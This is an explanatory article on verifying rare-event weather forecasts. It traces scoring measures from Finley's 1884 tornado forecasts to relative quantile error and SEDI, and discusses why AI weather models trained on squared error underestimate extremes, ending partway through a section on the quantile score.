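# Relative Quantile Error and the Symmetric Extremal Dependence Index: Measuring Bias and Detection Skill in Rare-Event Forecasts

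## Rare events, and the two questions a forecast of them must answer

Relative quantile error (RQE) and the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) are measures that meteorologists use to judge forecasts of rare weather such as gales, cloudbursts and heatwaves. Both are used in forecast verification, which compares forecasts with what happened. Rare events make that comparison awkward, because a forecaster who never predicts them is nearly always right. The standard illustration dates from 1884, when Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published an experiment in forecasting tornadoes.

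### Finley's tornadoes

Twice a day from March to May, Finley used the latest weather map to forecast whether conditions would be favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for the next eight hours. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during that period. In *The Finley Affair*, Murphy (1996) pooled the results into a table that Finley never drew up, in which each case is one district in one forecast period.

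| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits (a) | 72 false alarms (b) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses (c) | 2,680 correct negatives (d) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Statisticians call this a contingency table. Finley's own measure was the percentage of correct forecasts of either kind, which here is (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%.

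Objections arrived within weeks. A correspondent to *Science* who signed as "G" wrote that "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G was the geologist G. K. Gilbert, though nobody has shown it. Gilbert certainly made the same complaint under his own name that September. Someone without any weather data could have said "no tornado" all 2,803 times and been right 2,752 times (98.2%). Finley's percentage counts a correct "no tornado", which is easy to achieve, the same as a correct "tornado", and 99 of every 100 of his correct forecasts were "no tornado".

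To fix this, Gilbert left out the correct negatives and divided the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which gave 28 / 123, or 0.228. He thought this was not quite fair either, since some hits come by luck. Someone who issued 100 tornado warnings at random over the 2,803 cases, 51 of which had tornadoes, could expect 100 × 51 / 2,803 hits, or about 1.8. Subtracting these lucky hits from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the score to 0.216.

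The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied in *Science* in November with a different approach. He imagined an infallible witness who answers a share *i* of the questions and an ignorant witness who answers the rest, saying "tornado" at random a share *j* of the time. Together they forecast a tornado in a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* of the cases that have one and a share (1 − *i*)*j* of the cases that do not. The difference is *i*, which for Finley is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. His record is what would be expected if a perfect forecaster had answered a little over half the cases and a guesser had answered the rest.

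The same 2,803 forecasts score 0.966, 0.228, 0.216 or 0.523, depending on the measure. All four scores are calculated correctly, but each measure weights the four cells differently.

### Reading the table

Six simple ratios recur throughout the literature on rare events.

| Measure | Formula | Finley | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (a+c)/(a+b+c+d) | 0.018 | Share of all cases that had a tornado |
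| Hit rate (H) | a/(a+c) | 0.55 | Share of tornado cases that Finley forecast |
| False-alarm rate (F) | b/(b+d) | 0.026 | Share of tornado-free cases for which he forecast a tornado |
| False-alarm ratio | b/(a+b) | 0.72 | Share of his tornado forecasts that came to nothing |
| Frequency bias | (a+b)/(a+c) | 1.96 | Tornado forecasts per tornado case |
| Critical success index (CSI) | a/(a+b+c) | 0.23 | Hits as a share of hits, false alarms and misses |

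The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio are easy to confuse, partly because both are abbreviated FAR. For Finley's forecasts, the rate is the 72 false alarms divided by the 2,752 cases without a tornado, or 0.026, and the ratio is the same 72 divided by the 100 warnings, or 0.72. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects its authors' own earlier mislabelling of the measure. It also surveys American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 and reports that 10 of the 26 articles using the terms departed from the accepted definitions. SEDI is calculated from the hit rate and the false-alarm *rate*, so using Finley's ratio of 0.72 by mistake would make his forecasts look worse than chance.

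Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much on its own. A forecaster can get a hit rate of 1 by always warning and a false-alarm rate of 0 by never warning.

Finley's frequency bias of 1.96 shows that he forecast tornadoes about twice as often as observers reported them. Whether that was a fault depends partly on how serious a miss is. The online guide *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where deliberate over-forecasting can be justified even if it produces many false alarms. The answer also depends on how complete the observations were. Finley complained that his reports, from some 800 stations, could not cover the districts adequately, so a few of the 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

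Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) point out in *The extreme dependency score* that the CSI is the same measure Gilbert used to get 0.228. It is still widely used. Gilbert had already noticed that its value depends on how common the event is. For very rare events, it typically falls towards zero even when the forecasts have skill.

### From yes and no to numbers

Unlike Finley's yes-or-no forecasts, a modern weather model's forecasts are quantities, such as millimetres of rain or metres per second of wind, so someone has to decide which values count as an event. They usually set a threshold and call any value above it an exceedance. A hit is then a case in which the forecast and the observation both exceed their thresholds.

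The threshold may be a fixed amount, such as 25 mm of rain in a day, or it may be a quantile. A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a given share of the data lies, so 99% of values lie below the 99th percentile. Stephenson and colleagues used 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals from Eskdalemuir in Scotland. About a tenth of them exceeded 5 mm, so 5 mm is roughly the 90th percentile for that gauge. Setting the observed threshold at a percentile also fixes the base rate in advance, because about 10% of cases will exceed the 90th percentile and about 1% will exceed the 99th. Percentiles can also be set to match the local climate. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023) gives the example of rain that would be extraordinary in the Sahara but unremarkable at Big Bog in Hawaii, one of the wettest places on Earth.

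A deterministic forecast gives a single value for each place and time. An ensemble forecast consists of many runs with slightly different starting conditions or random elements, and the share of runs that produce a gale estimates its probability. Many runs are useful because nearly identical starting conditions can lead to different weather, and an unlikely extreme may turn up in only a few of them. Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004), in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, regard probabilities as the ideal way to forecast such events, but note that forecasters and decision-makers generally apply a threshold to turn them into yes-or-no forecasts. The contingency table requires forecasts in this form.

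Lead time is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes.

Physics-based models, also called numerical weather prediction, calculate the future state of the atmosphere from equations for its motion, heat and moisture. The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. The model in *ExtremeCast* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes 69 variables on a global grid of 721 by 1,440 points and predicts their values six hours later. It forecasts five days ahead by repeating this step 20 times, using each output as the next input.

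The past weather usually comes from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction that blends old observations with a physics-based model to give every grid point a value at every time. ECMWF's ERA5 is the most widely used. Researchers commonly train AI models on it and also use it as the "observed" weather when they score those models. But *Kunyu* (2023) notes that ECMWF generates ERA5 by running an adapted version of the IFS, so ERA5 may share some of that model's biases.

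The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, but one model in its comparison came last when scored against the starting fields of ECMWF's own forecasts and clearly beat the IFS on every score for extremes when scored against ERA5. With each reference, at least one AI model seems to outperform the IFS, though not necessarily the same one.

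### Strength and placement

Finley's table covers 2,803 cases, with 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornado cases. Those totals fix the frequency bias at 1.96, but they allow any number of hits from 0 to 51. Chance alone would have given Finley about two hits. He had 28, and the other three cells of the table follow from that number and the totals by subtraction. How often he forecast tornadoes is therefore separate from whether he forecast them for the right districts at the right times.

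With quantities in place of yes and no, the same separation applies to how strong the forecast extremes are. Take five days of peak wind, in metres per second, and two invented forecasts of them:

| Day | Observed | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 4 |

Forecast A contains the observed values in the wrong order. Its maximum wind speed is therefore correct, and it exceeds 25 m/s on one day out of five, as the observations do. But it puts the storm on day 1 instead of day 3, which gives one false alarm, one miss and no hits. Forecast B is 20% too low every day and never reaches 25 m/s, so it also misses the storm at that threshold. But its highest value falls on the right day, so a user who knew about the bias could lower the warning threshold to 20 m/s and catch the storm with no false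 alarm. With A, any threshold low enough to give a warning on day 3 also gives false alarms on days 1 and 5.

Evaluating a forecast of rare events therefore involves two questions: whether its extremes are strong and frequent enough, and whether they occur where and when the observed ones do.

Strength and frequency go together because both come from comparing the distribution of all forecast values with that of all observed values, regardless of which forecast belongs to which observation. The frequency bias compares how often each exceeds a fixed threshold. One can instead fix a share, such as the top 1%, and compare the values at which it begins, which are quantiles. If the forecast's 99th percentile of wind speed is 20 m/s and the observed one is 25 m/s, the forecast will also exceed 25 m/s too rarely.

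The answer can change from one threshold to the next. *PARDIG* (2026), a study that estimates rainfall from satellite observations, plots frequency bias against rain rate for several products. ERA5 and ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts both produce rain too often at 0.2 mm per hour, the lightest rate on the plot. Beyond 5 mm per hour, their frequency bias falls rapidly towards zero, which means they hardly produce such rain. An AI model that reproduced ERA5's heavy rain perfectly would therefore also produce too little of it.

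RQE addresses the question of strength. *FourCastNet* (2022), the paper on an early AI weather model, first examined a single forecast time. Both FourCastNet and the IFS underestimated extreme rain, while FourCastNet underestimated extreme wind and the IFS overestimated it. One date cannot reveal a systematic tendency, so the paper defined RQE to compare high quantiles over many dates and lead times. Because RQE uses only the two sets of quantiles, forecast A would score perfectly.

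Assessing placement requires comparing each forecast value with the observation for the same place and time. Ferro and Stephenson (2011) introduced SEDI in *Extremal Dependence Indices* to measure how strongly forecast and observed exceedances are associated, in a way that stays informative as the events become rarer.

A contingency table built from raw forecasts does not separate the two kinds of error. At 25 m/s, forecast B has a hit rate of zero, just like forecast A, although B gets only the strength wrong. Ferro and Stephenson encountered this problem with a forerunner of SEDI. They advised adjusting the forecasts first, so that they contain as many events as the observations, and reporting the original bias alongside the score.

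## How relative quantile error is computed

For a single global map, of wind speed for example, the calculation of RQE has four steps:

1. Choose 50 levels from the 90th to the 99.99th percentile, evenly spaced in the logarithm of the exceedance probability, which is the share of grid points above the level.
2. Sort the forecast values and the true values separately, and read off both quantiles at each level.
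3. Subtract the true quantile from the forecast quantile, and divide the difference by the true quantile.
4. Add up the 50 results.

With Q for a true quantile and Q̂ for the forecast quantile at the same level, the formula is

RQE = Σ (Q̂ − Q) / Q

Step 3 keeps the sign of the difference, so RQE is negative when the forecast's extremes are too weak and positive when they are too strong. The division removes the units, which puts wind and rain on the same scale. It also makes a shortfall of 3 m/s give a larger relative error when the true quantile is 12 m/s than when it is 30 m/s.

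Here is an invented example with four levels instead of 50:

| Percentile | True wind (m/s) | Forecast wind (m/s) | Difference | Difference / true wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 99th | 18 | 17 | −1 | −0.056 |
| 99.9th | 24 | 21 | −3 | −0.125 |
| 99.99th | 30 | 24 | −6 | −0.200 |

The last column sums to −0.38 and its mean is −0.095, so the forecast's high quantiles are 9.5% too low on average. More than half of the total comes from the 99.99th percentile.

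### The spacing of the levels

The exceedance probability falls from 0.1 at the 90th percentile to 0.0001 at the 99.99th. Even spacing in its logarithm means that each level has about 13% fewer points above it than the one before. A grid of 721 by 1,440 points has 1,038,240 points in all, and the levels divide them like this:

| Part of the distribution | Grid points in it | Levels in it |
|---|---|---|
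| Top 10% to top 1% | 93,442 | 17 |
| Top 1% to top 0.1% | 9,344 | 16 |
| Top 0.1% to top 0.01% | 934 | 17 |

About a third of the weight therefore goes to points between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and another third to those between the top 0.1% and the top 0.01%. *FourCastNet* justifies this emphasis by noting that the model's forecasts generally match ERA5 closely up to around the 98th percentile. If the levels were evenly spaced in percentile, 40 of the 50 would lie below that point, where errors are mostly close to zero, compared with only 12 under logarithmic spacing.

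The paper stops at the 99.99th percentile, which only about 104 pixels per map exceed. Its reason for going no higher is that the quantiles would rest on fewer than 1,000 pixels per map and vary too much, but this is already true of the pixel counts for the 17 highest levels, since roughly 1,000 pixels lie above the 99.9th percentile. Near the equator, each pixel is about 30 km across, so 104 of them cover some 94,000 square kilometres, a little more than Portugal, and one large storm may be enough to set the top quantile for the whole globe on a given day.

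*FourCastNet* takes the spacing of its percentiles from Fildier, Collins and Muller (2021), in *Distortions of the Rain Distribution With Warming, With and Without Self-Aggregation*, a study of how tropical rainfall changes when the sea warms and storm clouds cluster together. They calculated hourly rainfall at the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles and beyond, with ten levels for each tenfold drop in exceedance probability, and described this as a traditional way to quantify extreme rain. The levels are also useful because they translate easily into frequencies. At a typical point, rain exceeds the 99.9th percentile in one hour out of 1,000.

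Fildier and colleagues compared two climates percentile by percentile and expressed the change as a fraction, which is close to what step 3 does with a forecast and the truth. They left the result as a curve instead of summing it. A sum can hide differences between percentiles, and their explanation of how heavy rain responds to warming differed between the 99.9th and 99.999th percentiles. *FourCastNet* applied the comparison to forecasts, introduced the sum and named it relative quantile error.

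Later in 2022, Bi, Xie and colleagues used the same formula in *Pangu-Weather* for an AI weather model built at Huawei. They describe the levels as spaced linearly "in the logarithmic scale" between 90% and 99.99%. Read literally, this means the logarithm of the percentile itself, which would put only five of the 50 levels above the 99th percentile. They say they are following FourCastNet, so they presumably meant the logarithm of the exceedance probability, but someone reproducing the score from their description could easily use the wrong levels.

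### One map at a time, or all maps together

A verification study covers many forecasts, and the formula does not specify which values to sort together. *FourCastNet* computes an RQE from the quantiles within each map, then averages over starting dates. For 2018 it used 178 starting dates for wind and 180 for rain, two days apart. Bi and colleagues pool the values from all maps with the same lead time. All their three-day forecasts of a variable, for example, give one set of forecast quantiles and a single RQE.

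The two methods can give different answers for the same forecasts. Suppose there are only two days, and the maximum is the only quantile used. On the quiet day, the true and forecast maxima are both 10 m/s. On the stormy day, the true maximum is 40 m/s and the forecast maximum is 30 m/s. The errors for the two maps are 0 and −25%, which average −12.5%. When the maps are pooled, the true maximum is 40 m/s and the forecast maximum is 30 m/s, so the error is −25%. The results differ because the stormiest days determine the top quantiles of the pool, while averaging gives each day equal weight.

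Averaging also makes the score sensitive to timing, which RQE is not supposed to measure. Suppose the true maxima are 20 m/s on the first day and 40 m/s on the second, and a forecast swaps them. The pooled error is zero because the two sets of values are the same. The errors for the individual maps are +100% and −50%, which average to +25%, so the forecast seems to exaggerate extremes even though it contains the right values. This happens because an overestimate can be off by more than 100% of the true value, while an underestimate of a positive quantity such as wind speed cannot.

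The discrepancy is probably much smaller for the whole globe than in these examples, because there is nearly always a severe storm somewhere, so the top quantiles change less from day to day. It would matter more for a single country. Neither paper reports its results both ways.

With a separate RQE for every map, *FourCastNet* can show how much the score varies between dates, and it plots the middle half of the values around the average. Pooling the maps gives steadier quantiles because more values lie above each one. With 180 maps pooled, about 18,700 values would lie above the 99.99th percentile, instead of 104 in a single map. Fildier and colleagues could study the 99.999th percentile because fifty days of hourly output on their 256 by 256 grid gave them 79 million values, nearly 800 of which lay above it.

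### Choosing the variable and the region

Dividing by the true quantile makes sense only for variables with a natural zero, such as rainfall and wind speed. Zero is arbitrary for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so the relative error depends on the unit. If the true quantile is 27 °C and the forecast quantile is 24 °C, the forecast is 11% too low in Celsius but 1% too low in kelvin.

*Kunyu*, which introduced another AI model in 2023, deals with this by scoring some variables as anomalies, meaning departures from their 1990–2019 average. These variables are temperature at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 km up, and geopotential at 500 hPa, which describes how high that pressure level lies. An anomaly of zero means normal conditions, while unusually high and unusually low anomalies are both extreme, so the paper computes RQE at each end of the distribution and averages the two.

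Sea-level pressure needs similar treatment because the dangerous values are the low ones. Suppose the true low quantile is 953.25 hPa and the forecast quantile is 963.25 hPa. The relative error of the raw values is +1%, which looks like a slight overestimate. *Kunyu* first subtracts the standard pressure of 1,013.25 hPa, giving −60 and −50. The error becomes 10 / −60, or −17%, and the negative sign indicates that the forecast low is too shallow. The size of the error still depends on the reference pressure, and would be −21% if measured from 1,000 hPa.

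The papers also use different measures of wind. *FourCastNet* and *Pangu-Weather* report RQE for U10, the east–west component of the wind at a height of 10 metres, which is positive when the wind blows towards the east and negative when it blows towards the west. By the published definition, the top quantiles of U10 therefore include strong westerlies but leave out equally strong easterlies, which lie at the bottom of the distribution. *Kunyu* uses wind speed at 700 and 850 hPa, so its top quantiles include strong wind from any direction.

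*Kunyu* also leaves out everything north of 60°N and south of 60°S. The cells of a regular latitude-longitude grid get narrower towards the poles, so these two regions contain a third of the grid points but only about 13% of the Earth's surface. Because the RQE formula counts every grid point equally, including them would give polar weather more influence than its area justifies.

### Early results

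*FourCastNet* compared its model with IFS forecasts from 2018, using ERA5 as the truth. On average, both models underestimated U10 extremes by a few percentage points, with a negligible difference between them, so the IFS's overestimate of extreme wind in the single forecast the paper examined first was not typical. For six-hour rainfall, the paper reports an RQE of about −35% for FourCastNet and −15% for the IFS. It relates FourCastNet's larger underestimate to its smoother rain fields.

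Bi and colleagues computed RQE at lead times of up to seven days for the east–west wind at 10 m (U10) and at 500 hPa, and for specific humidity (the amount of water vapour in the air) at 500 hPa. RQE was negative throughout. It generally became more negative with lead time for the AI models but stayed mostly flat for the IFS. Pangu-Weather underestimated extreme wind at 500 hPa more than the IFS did, and extreme humidity less. For U10, it was much better than the IFS for the first three days and slightly worse after that.

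The U10 result may compare RQEs that were computed in different ways. Bi and colleagues could not download all of the IFS's surface forecasts, and for surface variables they took some figures for the IFS and FourCastNet from the plots in *FourCastNet*. They report doing this for their general accuracy scores but do not say whether they also did it for RQE. If they did, they compared a pooled RQE for Pangu-Weather with averages over separate maps for the other two models.

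*Kunyu* widened the comparison to five AI models, again for 2018, with 142 starting times. It scored the AI models against ERA5 and the IFS's high-resolution forecast, known as HRES, against ECMWF's own analyses, which are the fields from which its forecasts start. Its main findings were:

| Model | RQE results in *Kunyu* |
|---|---|
| GraphCast (Google DeepMind) | Strongest underestimation of extremes overall |
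| FourCastNet | Underestimates extremes of many variables |
| Pangu-Weather | Clearly underestimates extreme wind, does better on deep lows |
| HRES | Mostly unbiased for wind and deep lows, overestimates anomalies at long lead times |
| Kunyu-Legacy | Little bias for wind, strongest overestimation of deep lows and anomalies |
| Kunyu | Generally closest to zero, with some errors in both directions |

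Kunyu and Kunyu-Legacy share an architecture. Kunyu-Legacy was trained only to minimise forecast error, while Kunyu's training also used a second network that learned to tell forecasts from real weather. GraphCast's position is striking because it scored very well on conventional accuracy measures. The HRES result is also striking because a physics-based model can evidently exaggerate some extremes. Pangu-Weather and Kunyu-Legacy showed a similar tendency for anomalies, which the paper attributes largely to biases that ERA5 may have inherited from the IFS.

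A later comparison supports the pattern that Bi and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues report that RQE became more negative with lead time for most machine-learning models they tested, but not for the physics-based model or their own model, which they trained with a penalty designed to prevent underestimation.

### A sum or a mean?

*FourCastNet* defines RQE as a sum over 50 quantile levels, without dividing by the number of levels, but reports the results as percentages. The size of the errors is therefore uncertain by a factor of 50. If the reported −35% is the sum, FourCastNet's high rainfall quantiles were too low by only 0.7% on average. If it is the mean, they were too low by 35% on average, and the formula as printed would have given −17.5. For the IFS, the corresponding shortfalls are 0.3% and 15%.

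The mean is a much more plausible reading. The paper says that FourCastNet "underestimates the extreme percentiles by" about 35%, which would be an odd way to describe a shortfall of 0.7%. It also treats the result as unsurprising, given how smooth the model's rain looks beside ERA5's. And if the few percentage points for wind were a sum, both models' extreme quantiles would be accurate to within about a tenth of a percent, which is hard to believe for forecasts several days ahead.

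On that reading, the errors at the highest levels must be even larger. If the close match below the 98th percentile also holds for rain, the first 12 levels contribute almost nothing, and the other 38 must average about 46% too low to produce a mean of −35%.

The documentation for FourCastNet's public code, by Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, does not settle the question, because it lists two conventional accuracy scores among the outputs of the forecasting scripts but does not mention RQE. Bi and colleagues give the same sum and plot their results as curves, but do not discuss how to interpret the totals.

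A mean is easier to use because a sum grows with the number of levels. The four-level example above has a sum of −0.38. With 50 levels and the same average error of −9.5%, the sum would be about −4.8, even though the forecast would be no worse. Dividing by the number of levels does not change the sign or the ranking of models scored at the same levels, so the ambiguity does not affect those findings.

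More recent papers have used the name RQE for other calculations. Dodson and Dutta (2025) complain in *Signature Kernel Scoring Rule* that AI weather forecasting has no standard set of scores and that each new model comes with different ones. *ExEBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI models on extreme events, reports a separate RQE for each percentile it uses, from the 80th to the 98th. *FourCastNet* found that errors begin at about the 98th percentile, where this range ends. *ExEBench* also says that negative values indicate underestimation, but its formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so the result cannot be negative for a positive quantity.

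The abbreviation can even stand for relative *quartile* error, as it does in *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025). *TianQuan-S2S* (2025), whose model forecasts weeks ahead, keeps the original name but uses it for a different kind of measure, which compares the quantiles of a probability forecast with a single observed value, using a weighted average. The 90th percentile of a good probability forecast should lie above the observed value nine times out of ten, so a gap between the two does not indicate an error.

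## What a negative relative quantile error means, and what the number hides

A model trained to minimize squared error can predict extremes that are too weak even when its forecasts are the best possible by that measure. Suppose tomorrow's wind has a one-in-five chance of reaching 30 m/s and will otherwise reach 10 m/s. The expected squared error is 320 for a forecast of 30 m/s and 80 for a forecast of 10 m/s. It is lowest, at 64, for a forecast of 14 m/s, which is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes but matches neither of them. A model that forecasts 14 m/s on every such day never predicts a storm, so its RQE is negative.

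AI weather models typically learn by minimising squared or absolute error. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, explain that squared error favours the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given what is known when the forecast starts, while absolute error favours the conditional median. The median in the example is 10 m/s, so a model trained on absolute error would forecast that speed until the probability of the storm reached one half.

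### The normal case

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much squared error damps a forecast of a single variable. The outcome is an anomaly with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The forecast is also normal with a mean of 0. It has standard deviation s and correlation r with the outcome, so its mean squared error is

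MSE = s² + 1 − 2sr

For a given r, this is smallest when s = r, where it equals 1 − r². So the best forecast varies less than the outcome unless the correlation is perfect.

The RQE follows from r, the ratio of the forecast spread to the true spread. If the true quantile at some upper level is z, the forecast quantile is rz, so the relative error is (rz − z) / z = r − 1, which is the same at every upper level. With r = 0.8, every upper forecast quantile is 20% too low.

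A 20% loss of strength reduces how often the forecast predicts the event by much more than 20%. The outcome exceeds 2.33 standard deviations above average 1% of the time. The forecast reaches that value only when it is 2.33 / 0.8 = 2.91 of its own standard deviations above average, which happens 0.18% of the time. It predicts the event only 0.18 times as often as the event occurs, which is a frequency bias of 0.18. The frequency bias is 0.55 for a base rate of 10% and 0.06 for a base rate of 0.1%.

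Dividing the forecast by r restores the missing spread and brings the RQE to zero, but the mean squared error rises to 2 − 2r:

| Correlation r | RQE (mean over levels) | Frequency bias at a 1% base rate | MSE of the mean forecast | MSE after dividing by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −5% | 0.72 | 0.098 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | −20% | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | −40% | 0.005 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The stretched forecast ranks the days in the same order as before, so it contains no new information. It is also less trustworthy on any one day. With r = 0.8, outcomes average 2.0 after either an unstretched forecast of 2.0 or a stretched forecast of 2.5. Even with an RQE of zero, the stretched forecast underestimates the worst days on average. When the outcome is 3, it averages only 2.4.

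Real AI forecasts also predict extremes too rarely. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues tested three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, at lead times from one to ten days. The models predicted records between 0.10 and 0.60 times as often as records occurred. For HRES, the physics-based forecast, the ratio was 0.95 for cold, 0.99 for wind and 1.52 for heat. The study also separated errors due to miscalibration from errors due to missing information, and found that all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less.

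Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) judge the damped forecasts even more favourably in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They corrected each model's systematic biases before scoring it, and found that GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, were generally more informative about extremes than HRES. They give the example of a forecaster who receives a temperature forecast just below the warning threshold. If similar forecasts have often preceded extreme heat, the forecaster can still conclude that extreme heat is a real possibility.

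HRES keeps its extremes because it simulates one possible course of the weather instead of an average over many. In the normal case, such a forecast has s close to 1, an RQE close to zero and the larger squared error in the last column of the table. The average of many physics-based runs would be smooth too, and *Kunyu* argues that AI models trained on forecast error should be compared with that average, not a single run. The gap in RQE between GraphCast and HRES is therefore partly due to the difference between these two kinds of forecast. Someone who wants the best single guess at tomorrow's wind may reasonably prefer the forecast with the worse RQE.

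### Smoothing across a map and over time

On a weather map, the damping depends on the size of the feature. Subich and colleagues split each map into waves of different lengths and show that the normal result holds for each length separately. The best amplitude, as a fraction of the true amplitude, equals the coherence, which corresponds to the correlation in that result. Short waves are harder to predict than long ones, so they lose more amplitude.

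The study tracked amplitude and coherence during the training of a coarse version of GraphCast. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the two stayed close after a brief initial adjustment. The model first smoothed these waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. The full GraphCast has grid points about 28 km apart at the equator, but Subich and colleagues put its effective resolution at 1,250 km. Further training with a loss that treats amplitude and coherence separately brought it to 160 km, which is strong evidence that squared error had caused most of the smoothing.

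Meteorologists call the underlying problem the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm at full strength in the wrong place adds to the squared error twice, where the storm occurred and where it was forecast. A forecast that leaves the storm out adds to the error only where the storm occurred.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives the mean squared error of a forecast that shifts a wave of amplitude A sideways as A²(1 − cos φ), where φ is the shift as an angle and 360° is a whole wavelength. Leaving the wave out gives an error of A²/2, which is smaller once the shift exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. That is about 33 km for a wave 200 km long and more than 1,300 km for one 8,000 km long. For a 50 km shift, the paper reports an error 1,600 times as large for the shorter wave. This uses an approximation for small shifts, and the full formula gives about 1,300 times. Either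 way, the error is far larger for the shorter wave, which is why small, intense features disappear first.

Position errors grow with lead time, and the smoothing spreads to larger features. By day 15, according to the same paper, features with wavelengths up to about 1,300 km are heavily blurred. This fits the results of Bi and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues, in which RQE became more negative with lead time for most AI models but not for the physics-based model.

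Bi and colleagues blame errors that accumulate as a model repeatedly takes its own output as input. In a simple linear system, the two explanations are equivalent. If the best forecast one day ahead keeps 97% of today's anomaly, seven such steps keep 0.97⁷, or 81%, which is also the best forecast a week ahead. Real weather is not linear, so repeated steps may add further errors.

*Kunyu*'s results show that training does not always weaken a model's extremes. *Kunyu* attributes GraphCast's strong underestimation of extremes to training over long chains of forecast steps. Kunyu-Legacy, which was trained on chains of only four steps (one day), exaggerated some extremes and became less stable at longer lead times. Minimising forecast error produces the conditional mean only if the training succeeds, and training on one-day chains does not directly control the forecast for day seven. The paper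 also acknowledges that its models may not have fully converged.

### Other causes of weak extremes

A coarse grid weakens extremes by averaging over each cell. If four neighbouring points have 40, 10, 10 and 10 mm of rain, a cell that covers all four has 17.5 mm. *FourCastNet* notes this problem for rainfall, whose extremes sometimes occupy a single grid point. RQE reveals the loss only if the reference has finer detail, because averaging the forecast and the reference over the same large cells removes the peak from both.

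Widely spaced forecast times have a similar effect on daily extremes. If the temperature is 31 °C at noon, 34 °C at 3 p.m. and 30 °C at 6 p.m., a model that produces values only at noon and 6 p.m. underestimates the maximum by 3 °C, even if both values are perfect. For this reason, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, designed their model GEM-2 to predict daily maxima and minima directly.

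Noise in the inputs is another cause. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, analyses this effect in astronomy models that estimate the properties of stars from imperfect spectra. In a linear model with one input, noise multiplies the slope of the predictions against the truth by 1 / (1 + k²), where k is the noise divided by the true spread of the input. The slope falls by 1% when k = 0.1 and by 50% when k = 1, however much training data the model has.

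Ting's percentages are not RQEs. In the normal case, a slope of 0.5 means the correlation is √0.5, or 0.71, and the upper quantiles are 29% too low. Weather models also start from imperfect estimates of the atmosphere, so some damping of this kind is likely, but Ting's figures for starlight do not apply to them.

The cause of a negative RQE cannot be determined from the number alone. *FourCastNet* reports an RQE of about −15% for rain from the IFS, which was not trained to minimise squared error.

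You can't infer the correlation from the size of an RQE either, unless the variable is an anomaly. Suppose wind speed is roughly normal with a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 4 m/s, and a forecast with r = 0.8 shrinks departures from the mean to 0.8 of their size but leaves the mean unchanged. The forecast's 90th percentile is then 6.8% too low and its 99.99th is 12% too low, whereas for an anomaly both would be 20% too low. The errors are smaller for wind speed because the unchanged mean is part of every quantile, and they differ because the mean makes up a larger share of the 90th percentile than of the 99.99th.

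### Extremes in the wrong place

RQE is zero if a forecast has the right values in the wrong places. If someone used the observed weather of 2021 as the forecast for 2022, date by date, the pooled RQE would be close to zero because the two years would have similar distributions. But the forecast would contain no information about 2022 beyond the season and the local climate. RQE therefore needs to be paired with a second measure that is sensitive to where and when the extremes occur.

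One such measure is the quantile score, also called the pinball loss, which compares a forecast quantile with the outcome in each case. For a level α, a forecast quantile q and an outcome y, the score is

- α(y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast quantile
- (1 − α)(q − y) if it is at or below it

Lower scores are better. At the 90th percentile, an outcome 10 m/s above the forecast quantile q scores 9, while an outcome 10 m/s below it scores 1. Raising q slightly lowers the score by α per unit for each outcome above q and raises it by 1 − α per unit for each outcome below it. These changes balance when a share α of the outcomes lies below q, so the expected score is lowest when the forecast gives the true quantile. The measure in *TianQuan-S2S* lacks this property because it treats distances above and below the outcome alike.

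In a ten-day example, the wind is 10 m/s on nine days and 30 m/s on one. Forecast C gives a 90th percentile of 12 m/s for each calm day and 32 m/s for the stormy one. Forecast D swaps the 32 with the 12 from one of the calm days, so the two sets of forecast values are identical when compared without regard to day. The quantile score of C is 0.2 on every day. D scores 0.2 on eight days, 2.2 on the calm day with the false alarm and 16.2 on the day of the missed storm, for an average of 2.0, ten times worse than C.

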